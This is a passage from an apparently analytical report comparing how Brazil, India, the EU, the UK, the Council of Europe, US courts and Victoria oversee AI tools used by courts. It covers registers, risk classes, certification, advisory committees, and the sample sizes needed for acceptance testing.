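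The minutes also show that the working group on risk intended to give each court a protocol for analysing its own systems, not to validate those systems itself. Badaró, who took over as president in early 2026, has since gone further, saying in Correio Braziliense's *'Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça', diz conselheiro do CNJ sobre IA* (2026) that every court should ideally have its own AI tool and that the council would audit it. The courts reported 157 AI projects in late 2025. Auditing each of them once a year would mean about three audits a week, which a part-time committee with a two-person secretariat could not do.

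### What the courts told the committee

In November 2025 the committee sent the courts two questionnaires, one about the institution and one about each AI project. The results appear in CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of its 5 December meeting. Courts had registered 55 projects in Sinapses, while most of the others were unregistered or had no registration planned. Of the courts, 53% used licences they had bought, 23% used their own systems and 20% relied on free or paid personal accounts. Most courts either had not assessed whether they complied with Resolution 615 or were still adapting to it.

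The council's fuller reports give slightly different totals. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers 157 projects in 43 courts.

| Question about each project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it in Sinapses? | 51 yes, 42 soon, 21 with no intention, 24 "incompatible" or "not applicable" |
| What is its risk class? | 108 low, 6 high, 1 medium, 40 not yet assessed, 2 unknown |
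| Does it comply with Resolution 615? | 56 fully, 40 adapting, 61 not yet assessed |
| Are there reports on its performance? | 13 public, 53 internal, 21 in preparation, 70 none |

Courts had until about March 2026 to bring existing projects into compliance, so a missing entry in November 2025 was not necessarily a breach. The 21 projects that courts did not intend to register are harder to excuse, because the resolution requires an entry for every AI system in development or use. One court classified its project as medium-risk, a category that does not exist.

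Courts gave a low-risk label to 94% of the projects they had classified and a high-risk label to only six, yet 56 projects generate text such as orders and rulings. Judges may indeed decide the outcome before they ask for a draft, or courts may have chosen the label that lets them keep a commercial model. The questionnaire answers don't show which explanation is correct. Only two projects reported an impact assessment, so at least four of the six high-risk projects did not report one. Brochado and Soares (2026), in *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, link impact assessment to the limits of judicial self-regulation, and these figures support that link.

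The answers deserve some caution. According to the report's summary, all 157 projects started in 2024 or 2025, but its table gives 128. Technology staff filled in most of the institutional forms, according to CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), and they know more about a court's contracts than about what its judges do. In that report, 28 of 51 courts used bought licences, 11 used their own systems and 12 used personal accounts, half of them free. It also found that 45% of the courts had no formal guidance on personal use of AI. Only 31% automatically logged the use of generative AI in rulings, although just over a third said the question did not apply to them.

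Motta (2026), reporting on a newer survey of judges in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2 December), writes that their use of AI is rising fast but that, according to the council's data, only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. Some of that use may be missing from the register, which lists the courts' systems but not judges' private subscriptions.

AI adoption in courts often begins with a single judge who has a heavy caseload. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) describes Roberto Corcioli Filho, who moved to a civil court in São Paulo expecting to use AI to handle the volume. He worked out the routine with his staff and tells them to check everything. He may be more careful than any protocol would require, but a national supervisor would know about his routine only if he or his court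 reported it.

### Sinapses 2.0

At their meeting on 7 November 2025, committee members noted that few courts used the Sinapses register and decided to rethink its purpose (CNJ, *Ata n. 2395889*, 2025). A month later they discussed a plan called "Sinapses 2.0".

The current platform dates from when courts trained their own models and could share them as files. A court that rents a tool built on Gemini or GPT has no model to deposit. The new version would instead hold documents and data about each system, in three parts: systems that courts build, systems they buy or share, and how each court governs AI. Courts would update their entries continuously, and the annual surveys would end. According to the December minutes, the project already had a technical team and a budget.

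There seems to be no public sign that it has launched. In a February interview, Estado de Minas' *O novo Comitê Nacional de IA* (2026), Badaró listed updating Sinapses among his goals, along with secure official tools and a way to respond to incidents. The internal rules of April refer only to Sinapses. He also told Correio Braziliense that the platform held 174 projects, more than three times the 55 in the December minutes. Courts may have hurried to register before the March deadline. But 174 is also more than the total the courts had reported in November, so the two figures probably count different things, and old or abandoned entries may account for part of the gap.

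A better platform would make registration easier, but courts would still have little to gain from an entry that can prompt questions about a tool's risk class. The resolution allows the council to reward courts that cooperate on AI with prizes or priority for funds, but the council might do better to withhold money from unregistered tools.

### India's draft

India's proposal, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), is a draft by the Court's AI Committee. The Court published it on 3 June 2026 and gave the public only 17 days, until 20 June, to comment on its 57 regulations. The final text may differ from the provisions described here.

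The draft would set up a permanent, full-time Apex Body at the Supreme Court. Its twelve or more members would include two Supreme Court judges, two chief justices of High Courts (the highest state courts), two other High Court judges, experts in finance and cybersecurity, a lawyer, and an official from the electronics and IT ministry. The Chief Justice of India would choose at least ten of the members. The body probably could not be full-time, because most of its members would keep other posts.

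The ministry's seat fits poorly with the plan to keep supervision among judges, because the government is a party to many cases. The draft does not specify whether the official would vote. Brazil's original list of members had no such seat, although in 2025 the office that represents the federal government in court asked for the rules to include government lawyers.

Below the Apex Body, each High Court would have an AI Committee of at least three judges to approve and monitor the tools in its territory. A Secretariat under a district judge, with experts in technology, data science and law, would do the daily work. On paper this is better than Brazil's arrangement, where only 26 of the 51 courts surveyed had an AI committee.

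### The same eviction tool in India

| Question | Brazil | India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool? | The court that buys it | The High Court's AI Committee, in writing |
| Who decides how risky it is? | The court, from a national list; the national committee can change the class | The AI Committee, case by case, without a list |
| Does it need an impact assessment? | Only if it is high-risk | Always, before approval |
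| Where does the court register it? | Sinapses, one national platform | The court's own AI register |
| Do the parties learn of it? | From general notices; the judge chooses whether the ruling mentions it | Yes, if the tool materially assists in the case |
| Can a judge use a private account? | Yes, on conditions, if the court offers no tool of its own | Only with prior approval |

In India the vendor would first need written permission to work for the court. The AI Committee would then study an assessment of the tool's design, training data, bias, security and risk of error. It could also order a trial in a closed environment, where nobody may use the results in a real case. The draft's list of permitted uses includes summarising documents but not drafting rulings, so the committee would have to approve the latter separately and record its reasons.

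The Secretariat can approve a purely administrative tool faster, within 30 days, if the tool handles no personal data of the parties, does not affect rulings and resembles one already approved. This should leave the committees more time for tools like the one for evictions.

The draft refers to high-risk tools but does not define them. It calls for stronger safeguards wherever a tool affects personal liberty or "any lawful right", and an eviction plainly affects such a right. So the tool that a Brazilian court could call low-risk would face stricter safeguards in India, as would most tools that affect the substance of a case. An impact assessment of the tool would be mandatory either way.

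One of the draft's bans could make the procedure pointless. Courts may not use an "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system in any process that may materially affect a party's rights. A system counts as explainable if it can give an ordinary user an understandable account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind its output. A language model will produce such an account on request, but the account need not match how the model arrived at the answer. A strict reading would therefore ban the summarising tools that the draft permits elsewhere, while a loose one would allow any system that can generate an understandable explanation of its output. Because no authority may relax the ban, courts will probably read it loosely, but a strict High Court could still block tools that neighbouring High Courts use every day.

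Each court would keep its own register of approved tools, recording each tool's purpose, provider, approval, conditions, assessments, audits and incidents, which is far more than Brazil requires for a low-risk tool. The court would publish the register on its website, subject to confidentiality and security. Each High Court's committee would set the form of the register and of the impact assessment, so these could differ between High Courts. A research centre under the Apex Body would keep a central record of tools and evaluations, and the High Courts would send annual reports. Comparing one vendor's tool across the country could reveal a small bias, but it would still require combining many registers.

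### Up to twenty-six starting dates

The Chief Justice of India would decide when the regulations take effect in the Supreme Court. In each state, they would take effect when the chief justice of the High Court issues a notification. Each chief justice could choose different dates for different provisions, and the draft sets no deadline.

The reason is almost certainly constitutional. India's Constitution gives each High Court superintendence over the courts and tribunals in its territory and control over the district courts. The Supreme Court can overturn a High Court's rulings on appeal, but it doesn't run the High Courts. A national order on which software courts must use would invite a dispute about authority. Chief justices would also be more likely to enforce rules they had adopted themselves.

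This makes oversight much less unified. The Apex Body would set "minimum mandatory standards" for all courts, but those standards would bind a High Court only once its chief justice had brought the relevant provisions into force. Even the bans described as absolute in the draft would not apply before then. India has 25 High Courts. If each independently had a 90% chance of adopting the regulations within a year, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 7% (0.9 to the 25th power). The real chance is better, because chief justices watch one another and the Supreme Court can press them. But a single reluctant High Court would be enough to leave a gap, and a vendor that disliked the rules could sell there.

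Adopting the draft would not end the differences, because a chief justice could relax or modify any provision, except the bans, for a particular court, system or set of circumstances, within the draft's general principles. The chief justice would have to record the reasons and tell the Apex Body about a modification within two weeks, but would not need its consent. The Apex Body's listed powers don't include stopping a High Court from using a tool that the High Court has approved. They do include a general power to approve AI systems, but the draft doesn't explain how that fits with the High Court committees' power to do the same.

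A staggered start lets later states learn from earlier ones, and researchers could compare the two groups. But the early states would probably be those with the most money and the most enthusiastic judges, so the comparison would be much weaker than the randomized one in the Pakistani experiment with JudgeGPT.

Brazil's rules bind all the council's courts from the same day, but the survey suggests that many courts had not yet complied. India's draft would produce rules that apply in fewer places at first, perhaps with better compliance in each. Either way, a supervisor would have incomplete information about the tools in use.

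### No risk scores, but a presumption for adoption

India's ban on risk scoring is broader than Brazil's. Indian courts may not use AI to score people for any purpose, including to assess flight risk, the risk of reoffending, suitability for bail, or the credibility of parties or witnesses. A separate ban covers AI that predicts or infers how people in a case will behave.

The ban on risk scores means Indian supervisors do not have to decide which errors matter most, the question that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. It is also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to find a score. Courts probably lose little by it, since such scores seem to have had little effect on bail and sentencing decisions elsewhere. Indian judges still rely on their own guesses about who will abscond, however, and nobody audits those. The ban may also be harder to apply to language models. A bail summary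 that describes the accused as "likely to abscond" makes a prediction without a number, and someone would have to read the summaries to find it.

The draft presumes in favour of responsible adoption, "unless proved otherwise", for everything it does not ban. Courts must actively look for AI that improves access to justice, reduces delay or makes administration more efficient. Anyone who restricts or refuses a tool must give written reasons, and the restriction may go no further than the concern requires. The next regulation is headed "Innovation over Restraint".

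This choice is understandable, given the tens of millions of cases pending in Indian courts. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for allowing a bad tool than for not allowing a good one. Written reasons would protect a court from an arbitrary refusal.

A supervisor may suspect a fault that it cannot yet prove, since proving a small shift can take thousands of rulings. If a committee acting under the draft suspended the tool while it collected those rulings, the vendor or an enthusiastic court could object that no fault had been proved. The committee might well win, since the draft also requires caution where rights are at stake, but a clause allowing temporary suspension on reasonable suspicion would settle the question in advance.

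### Promoting and regulating in one body

The Apex Body's task would be "to regulate and promote" AI in the judiciary. Promotion would include building tools, since two of its committees, one of them for judicial work, are to "innovate, develop and deploy" tools that assist in adjudication. The Apex Body would also take the final decision on its committees' recommendations, set the standards that the tools must meet, approve systems and hear complaints about them.

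The objection is that a body like this would be checking its own work. Suppose its judicial committee builds a drafting tool, the Chief Justice praises it at a conference and forty district courts adopt it. If a High Court then reports that the tool understates tenants' defences, the people who must assess the report will be embarrassed if it is right. Even if they are honest, they may keep asking for more evidence. The draft also keeps audits in-house, so no outsider could press them.

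In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety from 1954 until 1974, when Congress split the two tasks, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation. Combining these roles may be worse for court tools in one respect. A reactor accident is hard to hide, but a slightly slanted summary harms people who never find out, so a body that both promotes and supervises the tool would feel less pressure to act.

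There is still a serious case for combining the roles:

- Expertise is scarce. Brazilian courts named a shortage of specialists as one of their biggest obstacles, and a country that struggles to staff one competent AI office for its courts may not manage two.
- People who build tools know how they fail. New York's committee could issue guidance but could not measure error rates, and a body with its own engineers and test cases could do both.
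- A regulator that only says no has little to offer judges. Brazilian judges who pay for their own accounts would probably stop if their court gave them something as good, and their use would then come under supervision.
- A body that answers only for safety has every reason to delay, because nobody blames it for the cases that a useful tool would have resolved sooner.

The last of these arguments is the strongest, but it supports giving both aims to the judiciary, not necessarily to the same people. India could keep one institution and still bar a tool's developers from voting on its approval, its suspension or complaints about it. The High Courts' AI Committees could provide some of this separation, since they would not have built the Apex Body's tools and could refuse them. But they would have to justify a refusal in writing against the Apex Body's own standards, and two of the Apex Body's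 members would be serving chief justices of High Courts.

Brazil has this conflict too, in its individual courts. Its national committee does not build tools, although the council behind it promotes shared ones and hands out the rewards. The courts own 133 of the 157 projects in the survey, and a court that has spent two years on a system decides for itself whether that system is high-risk. A Brazilian developer needs only the approval of its own court, whereas an Indian developer would at least have to go before a committee of High Court judges before launch.

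## Outside regulators, certifiers and advisory committees

Brazil and India leave judges to check AI tools that courts often chose or built themselves. Other governments and courts have tried to give this job to a body outside the judiciary, or have given it to one inside that can only advise. These bodies differ mainly in who sits on them, who funds them, what they can compel, and how they avoid interfering with judges.

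### The EU's general regulator

The European Union has no special supervisor for court AI. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that covers most sectors, sorts systems by risk and places heavy duties on the high-risk ones. The European Union (2024) classes systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Union's *Recital 61* cites the risk of bias, error and opacity where the right to a fair trial is at stake. Systems that give purely administrative help, such as removing names from rulings before publication, do not count as high-risk. A help page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives software that drafts judgments as an example of a high-risk system.

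The eviction tool that summarises files and drafts rulings would therefore be high-risk in an EU court. A product that only wrote the summaries might be exempt, because the Act excludes systems that only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. Brazil's list has a similar gap, but there the court chooses the risk class, while in the EU the vendor does. A vendor that claims the exemption must record its reasons and enter the tool in a public database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened that entry. The vendor must still state which of the Act's conditions for the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons, so a tenants' organisation could not read them there.

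The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should settle some borderline cases with examples. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes software that lawyers use, since lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. Clio, which now sells to both law firms and courts, could offer them much the same drafting engine and have to meet the high-risk obligations only for the courts' version.

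The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For court tools, the vendor itself certifies that it has done all this. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The court must assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, register its use, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool.

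Each member state must put either its data protection authority or an equally independent body in charge of the systems that courts use, and must fund it. Parliament or the government usually appoints the members, who can be removed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify. Members of New York's AI committee lack this protection, because one administrator can remove them at will. The European authorities know how to investigate a company that mishandles personal data, but probably few of their staff have had to judge whether a summary leaves out a tenant's best defence.

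The European Commission keeps part of the supervision. The 2026 amendments gave its AI Office sole charge of systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but made an exception for the administration of justice. If OpenAI sold courts a drafting tool built on GPT, a national authority would supervise the tool and the Commission would supervise the model. The Commission would handle a hidden limit in the model, like the one in Claude Fable 5, while the national authority would handle a slanted line in the tool's instructions. When a court's drafts start to drift, nobody may know at first which of these is the cause.

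The national authority can demand a vendor's documents and training data and, as a last resort, its source code. It can also order the vendor to correct a system or take it off the market. VIQ's Canadian parent could refuse to show Australia's courts its investigation report, but a vendor of court AI that refused an EU authority would risk a penalty. For most breaches the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure applying to small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk at most €120,000, and would probably worry more about losing the right to sell its only product.

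National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain the authority's documents on a system. If a body needs documents the authority doesn't have, the authority must get them from the vendor or the court. These bodies may then notice problems the authority has overlooked.

### How far the regulator may reach into a court

The European Union's *Article 74* (2024) requires that supervision not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with their activities "when acting in their judicial capacity". The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase to bar regulators from supervising courts' judicial work. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice read the phrase broadly, holding that a court acts judicially even when it lets journalists see papers from a case. Under that reading, the supervising authority could inspect the vendor's software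 but probably not a judge's prompts or discarded drafts.

Judges would be well protected, but faults would be harder to find. Finding the words missing from tenants' summaries requires seeing the summaries. The authority could run old files through the vendor's system itself, or ask courts for counts without names, and neither seems to interfere with judging. For anything more, it might depend on the courts' willingness to cooperate.

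An order to withdraw a drafting tool is a harder case. It binds the vendor and doesn't direct judges' rulings, but a court that depended on the tool would soon fall behind in its work. If a government had filled the authority with loyalists, it could use such an order to punish an uncooperative court. The conditions on appointment and dismissal make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The EU's own institutions have a separate supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, but its authority does not extend to the judicial work of the Court of Justice. This leaves the EU's highest court to supervise the AI its judges use in deciding cases.

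### A start date that moved

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the amending law took effect and moved the date for court AI to 2 December 2027. The reasons the European Union gave included delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Until then, a national authority, where one exists, has little to enforce against a drafting tool.

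A court tool lawfully put on the market before December 2027 need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same design, so a vendor that sold a tool to one court in November 2027 could supply it to courts across the EU for another 32 months without complying.

That rule suits a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory. Hosted software changes all the time, and the vendor, which learns of each change first, has a reason to call it minor or not mention it, because a significant change would end the exemption. Three lines of text were enough to alter Grok's behaviour, and it is unclear whether a regulator would count that as a change of design. For more than two and a half years, the transition may encourage vendors to keep quiet about the updates that courts most need to know about.

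The authority mostly cannot supervise judges' use of private accounts. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its maker intends, so ChatGPT does not become high-risk merely because a judge uses it. A court that adapted a general chatbot to draft its rulings might become the legal provider and take on a vendor's duties. The original maker would not have to help the court if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A judge who pastes a file into a chatbot at home could in theory also be considered a provider, but the authority would have no way of knowing.

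### A certifier that the British government refused

A regulator like the EU's mostly acts after a product is on sale. In March 2022 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, proposed a national body that would certify tools before use. The committee's report, *Technology rules?*, was chiefly about the police (UK Parliament, *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*, 2022), but the proposal covered the whole justice system and other public bodies. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reports that the committee also wanted a mandatory register of public-sector algorithms, with penalties for refusing to comply. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, the government would define when it would accept a moratorium, and the body could then refuse to certify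 a new tool.

The government rejected all of this in June 2022. It replied that certification "can also create false confidence and be prohibitively costly", according to Computer Weekly. Ministers also thought that moratoriums would use resources and delay new equipment. The House of Lords' *Technology rules* (2022) records that one peer called the reply "disappointing and complacent" in a debate that November.

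The concern about false confidence is sound. New York's approval of a product means only that it is technologically safe, and a busy judge could easily take it to mean more. But this is a reason to make certificates more informative by having them state the task, the version and the error rate. The cost objection is weaker, because a national body could reuse labelled test cases across all courts and later versions of a tool. Certification would still be too slow if each small update needed a new certificate, and neither side seems to have had a solution to that problem.

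Since then, expertise has grown on the government's side instead. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*, an Australian study that compares several countries, describes a Justice AI Unit that the UK's Ministry of Justice set up in 2024 and an action plan for adopting AI that the ministry released in July 2025. So the people with the most technical knowledge work for the ministry that wants the tools adopted, and judges review that ministry's decisions on prisons and probation. Judges have their own advisory group.

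### From certificate to questionnaire

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went into more practical detail. Its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on court AI in 2018. *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (Quiniou, 2020) sets out how a certifier could check a product against each of the charter's five principles.

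If certification was voluntary and required companies to disclose their source code, those with the most advanced algorithms might choose to go without it. If it was mandatory, Quiniou thought full access to the code perfectly feasible, as long as companies could share it in confidence with either the certifying committee or an independent AI officer. He also saw that a demanding mandatory scheme could shut out newcomers. He suggested that states select only open-source products from vendors, which would exclude Learned Hand and any other tool that relies on the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

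Some of his checks need no code. A certifier could change one detail in a file, such as a surname or a home address, and see whether the result changes. It could also run the same search from different user accounts to find out whether a legal search engine was profiling judges. The first check would expose an eviction tool that treated tenants with foreign names more harshly, but it would miss the tool that gives less space to short handwritten answers, because both versions of the file would contain the same short answer.

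Quiniou also recognised that a system that keeps changing needs continuous monitoring, so he proposed a software plug-in, built by or for CEPEJ, with permanent access to each certified product. The plug-in could have caught unannounced updates, but it would also have given an international body access to software that reads sealed files. He made a more troubling suggestion, that a company acting in good faith might escape part of its liability if a certified product went wrong. A litigant who lost a case because of a faulty tool could then find that the certificate protected the vendor from part of its liability.

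The Council of Europe's CEPEJ adopted the study in December 2020 and announced that an action plan would go to the Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit. In 2022, however, the working group chose to design a "support tool", which became CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023), revised in June 2025. Quiniou was one of its two developers. The officials who buy or build a system answer the tool's 29 questions themselves or ask the vendor to do so. If they cannot say clearly what problem the system should solve, for example, they are advised to reconsider deploying it. Nobody outside the court has to see or check the answers.

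CEPEJ explained that court decision makers would benefit from more practical guidance, and 29 plain questions probably do help a small court more than a plan for a certification department would. No certification scheme seems to have followed, and an article in the Italian legal journal *Questione Giustizia* now cites the study as an example of how CEPEJ clarifies its own principles. But the Open Government Partnership's *Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations from an alliance of governments and civil society groups, calls for a well-resourced independent body to monitor purchases and results and hear public complaints.

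### Committees that recommend

American courts have mostly chosen committees. On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on AI. The court appoints the committee's 18 members for staggered terms, and the courts' administrative office supports it. Ten members, including the chair, are serving or retired judges, and the others include a court clerk, lawyers, an academic and people from business. The committee will study risks, develop safeguards and ethical standards, recommend training and oversight, and report to the Supreme Court. It has no power to stop the use of a tool or demand anything from a vendor, although the Supreme Court has authority over the state's other courts.

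Under that court's AI policy, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes it, the use of AI by court staff "may be expected, should not be discouraged". A committee that found serious faults would therefore have to argue against its own court's stated preference, which is possible but would take courage.

Two of the Illinois members work for companies in the legal market. Dev Thain manages programmes at Spellbook, which sells AI software for drafting contracts, and Ashish Prasad is general counsel of HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence. There is no sign that either company sells drafting tools to Illinois courts, and people who work with such software know things about it that judges don't. Still, the committee will help write the safeguards that vendors must later meet. It could get the same knowledge by inviting company staff to give evidence instead of making them members.

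Georgia has also made a temporary group permanent. According to the Georgia Administrative Office of the Courts' *Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts*, the group's task is to assess the risks and benefits of generative AI and recommend ways to preserve public trust. Because it only makes recommendations, it can warn the state's judges about invented cases but cannot throw out an order that relies on them, as an appeals court did in *Shahid v. Esaam*.

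The federal judiciary has an advisory task force too. Robert Conrad, who directs the federal courts' administrative office, told Congress about it in 2025, after two district judges had reportedly used AI to write orders with serious factual errors, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That summer the judiciary issued interim guidance that allows experiments with AI within limits. When Jaitley and colleagues surveyed federal judges a few months later, nearly a quarter had no official AI policy for their staff. Apparently advice is slow to reach chambers or has little effect there.

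Courts can make binding rules without a new committee. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the administrative director of Arizona's courts must keep a list that classifies generative AI tools as approved for all purposes, approved for public content only, approved for non-production use, or prohibited. Connecticut's judicial branch inventories every AI system it uses each year. Neither measures how often a tool is wrong, but both provide a list that oversight can start from.

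### The bill in Congress

In 2026 members of both parties introduced the Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act, as H.R. 7997 in the House and S. 4154 in the Senate. The bill covers only speech-to-text software. A 15-member task force would study the software's accuracy, security and effect on privacy and constitutional rights, and make recommendations within 18 months. Four members would be federal officials, such as judges, prosecutors or court staff. The other eleven would come from outside and, according to MeriTalk, could have no ties to AI companies.

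The task force's subject, AI speech-to-text, is narrower than it should be but not trivial, since appeals depend on the transcript. FedScoop's *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill* reports that a spokesperson for Senator Peter Welch, one of the bill's sponsors, mentioned the Los Angeles drafting tool as an example of AI helping overworked courts. The task force would have no mandate to examine that tool.

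A ban on ties to AI companies is the clearest conflict-of-interest rule in any of the American arrangements, and Thain could not have joined a task force that had it. But it does not cover people who stand to lose work to the software. The National Court Reporters Association, whose members earn their living from the work the software would take over, advocated for the bill. Its president, Cindy Isaacsen, told FedScoop that the aim was to "pump the brakes", and that an automated system on trial in her local courthouse in Kansas had already suffered outages. Professional record keepers would be among the outside members. Their knowledge of how transcripts go wrong is hard to replace, but so is an engineer's expertise, and a fair rule would require both to declare their interests.

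It is also unclear who would set up the task force. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, would do so, while FedScoop says the judiciary would. The Justice Department prosecutes every federal criminal case, so it would be an odd choice to pick the people who assess how courts record testimony. The bill was before the judiciary committees of both chambers when FedScoop reported on it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

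### Leaving the choice of tools to judges

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, addressed AI in judicial systems in a 2025 report. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, she recommended that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to use, and that judiciaries test AI programs in closed environments first. Leaving the choice to judges guards against a ministry picking the software for the judges who review its decisions. It is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles practice of keeping judges out of contract negotiations.

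Satterthwaite's principle need not conflict with an outside regulator. If the regulator can only remove unsafe products, judges still choose among the rest. The principle would conflict with a body that prescribed one tool for every court.

The Victorian commission, which advises the government of the Australian state of Victoria on law reform, recommends that the governing council of Court Services Victoria create a technology and innovation committee. Court Services Victoria is an independent statutory body that took over the courts' administration from the justice department in 2014. Its council consists of the heads of the six court jurisdictions and some non-judicial members. The committee would include judges and staff from every jurisdiction, and outside experts when needed. The head of each jurisdiction would also appoint a judge or tribunal member to lead on AI, with time off from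 hearing cases. Administrators could then negotiate with vendors while judges who understand the tools decide what the courts need.

The reasons are practical. Three Victorian courts and tribunals each ran their own trial of AI transcription. An existing working group on AI has 17 members, nearly all in technology or administrative jobs, and little authority to make decisions. The commission fears that technical staff would treat bias as an engineering problem, while a judge would see it as a question of fair procedure.

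But the new committee would only make recommendations to the council, and the head of each jurisdiction would still decide what to do in that court. India's High Courts would have much the same freedom under the draft regulations. The committee's funding is not secure either, and a body that depends on an annual budget is easy to lose even if nobody wants to weaken it. An earlier committee on technology projects, chaired by the Chief Justice, closed in April 2024 because of financial constraints, just when the courts were beginning to need advice on generative AI.

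Some of these designs could be combined. From December 2027, a court in an EU country will have a regulator overseeing its vendor, and it could also have a committee of judges to choose the tools and an outside laboratory to test them. The table shows what each could contribute.

| Design | Who sits on it | Who pays | What it can compel | Protection for judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
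| General regulator (EU) | Data protection authority or an equally independent body | The state | Documents, data, corrections, withdrawal, fines | No interference with courts' judicial work | Law in force; duties for court AI start in December 2027 |
| National certifier (House of Lords committee) | A new national body | Public funds | Certification before use; registration, with penalties | Not worked out for courts | Government refused in 2022 |
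| International certifier (CEPEJ study) | CEPEJ, approved outside bodies or a mixture | Not settled | Source code, if certification were mandatory | Checks against profiling of judges | A self-assessment form exists instead |
| Judiciary-run body (Brazil; India's draft) | Mostly judges | The courts | Brazil: a higher risk class, limits on tools. India: approval before use | No ministry in charge, though courts often check their own systems | Brazil's at work since 2025; India's still a draft in June 2026 |
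| Standing advisory committee (Illinois, Georgia) | In Illinois, judges, lawyers, an academic and company staff | The courts | Nothing | It has no power over them | Both permanent |
| Temporary task force (bill in Congress) | Four federal officials, eleven outsiders without ties to AI companies | The federal government | Nothing | It would only study and report | In committee when last reported |
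| Committee under a courts council (Victoria) | Judges and staff of every jurisdiction | Court Services Victoria | Nothing; it advises the council | Each head of jurisdiction decides | Recommended |

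## Testing and auditing a system whose workings are secret

Both a regulator that can order a drafting tool off the market and a committee that can only advise against it must first find out whether the tool works. If the vendor keeps the workings secret, the cheapest way is black-box testing, which means giving the system files and judging only its outputs. An audit goes further, because the auditor has a right to inspect the system and its records. A court can learn more from black-box tests than critics of secrecy suggest, but it has to run enough of them and repeat them when the vendor changes the system.

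### Before the first real case

The impact assessment comes first and is mostly paperwork. The Supreme Court of India's draft would have it cover the tool's design and data, misuse, and the reporting of harm. In Brazil, representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should follow the assessment of high-risk tools and read the reports where possible.

An impact assessment can expose a purpose that nobody has thought through, or a plan to send sealed files abroad. It can't show how often the tool is wrong, because the assessor works largely from the vendor's description. An assessor who trusted Northpointe's manual for COMPAS would have approved a formula that the software did not seem to follow. Under the CNJ's definition, an impact assessment also may not violate the tool's intellectual property, which gives a vendor grounds to withhold information.

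The next step is a trial in an isolated environment, which India's draft lets the approving authority order "in suitable cases", with a time limit and written criteria such as accuracy, fairness and compatibility with the court's systems. Such trials are a good way to find tools that fail on scanned pages or contradict the law in simple cases. The isolation protects the court's network, but a hosted tool would still send every test file to the vendor, which could recognise the trial account and give it a better model than paying courts get. There is no sign that a court vendor has done this, and a court could make it harder by testing through an ordinary account.

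Trial runs also reveal little about how judges will use the tool. Testing it on motions that judges have already decided, as the Los Angeles court described, protects the litigants but can't show whether a draft would have swayed a judge who hadn't yet decided.

*Takshashila Policy Advisory*, comments on the draft by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, recommends that the assessment test this human oversight. Each system would log how often officers accept or override its output, and an officer who never overrides it would prompt an investigation. That signal is weak on its own, because a careful officer may have had no errors to correct. If a tool errs in 1% of its outputs, there is a 13% chance that a set of 200 contains no errors. A better test would be to plant known errors in practice files and count how many the reviewers catch. Williams considers that catch rate the most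 critical measure of whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

### How many cases a test needs

In the acceptance test, the court runs the tool on files with agreed answers and compares the result with a pass mark that it set in advance. Suppose the tool gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it makes no mistake in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the court needs enough cases that a tool with that rate would get through by luck no more than 5% of the time:

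(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

The last column below is based on the labelling effort in the Los Angeles debt study, where three students each spent about 14 minutes per case.

| Error rate the court wants to rule out | Cases needed if the tool makes no mistake | Cases needed if it makes one | Hours to prepare the answers (no mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 41 |
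| 1% | 299 | 473 | 209 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 21,000 |

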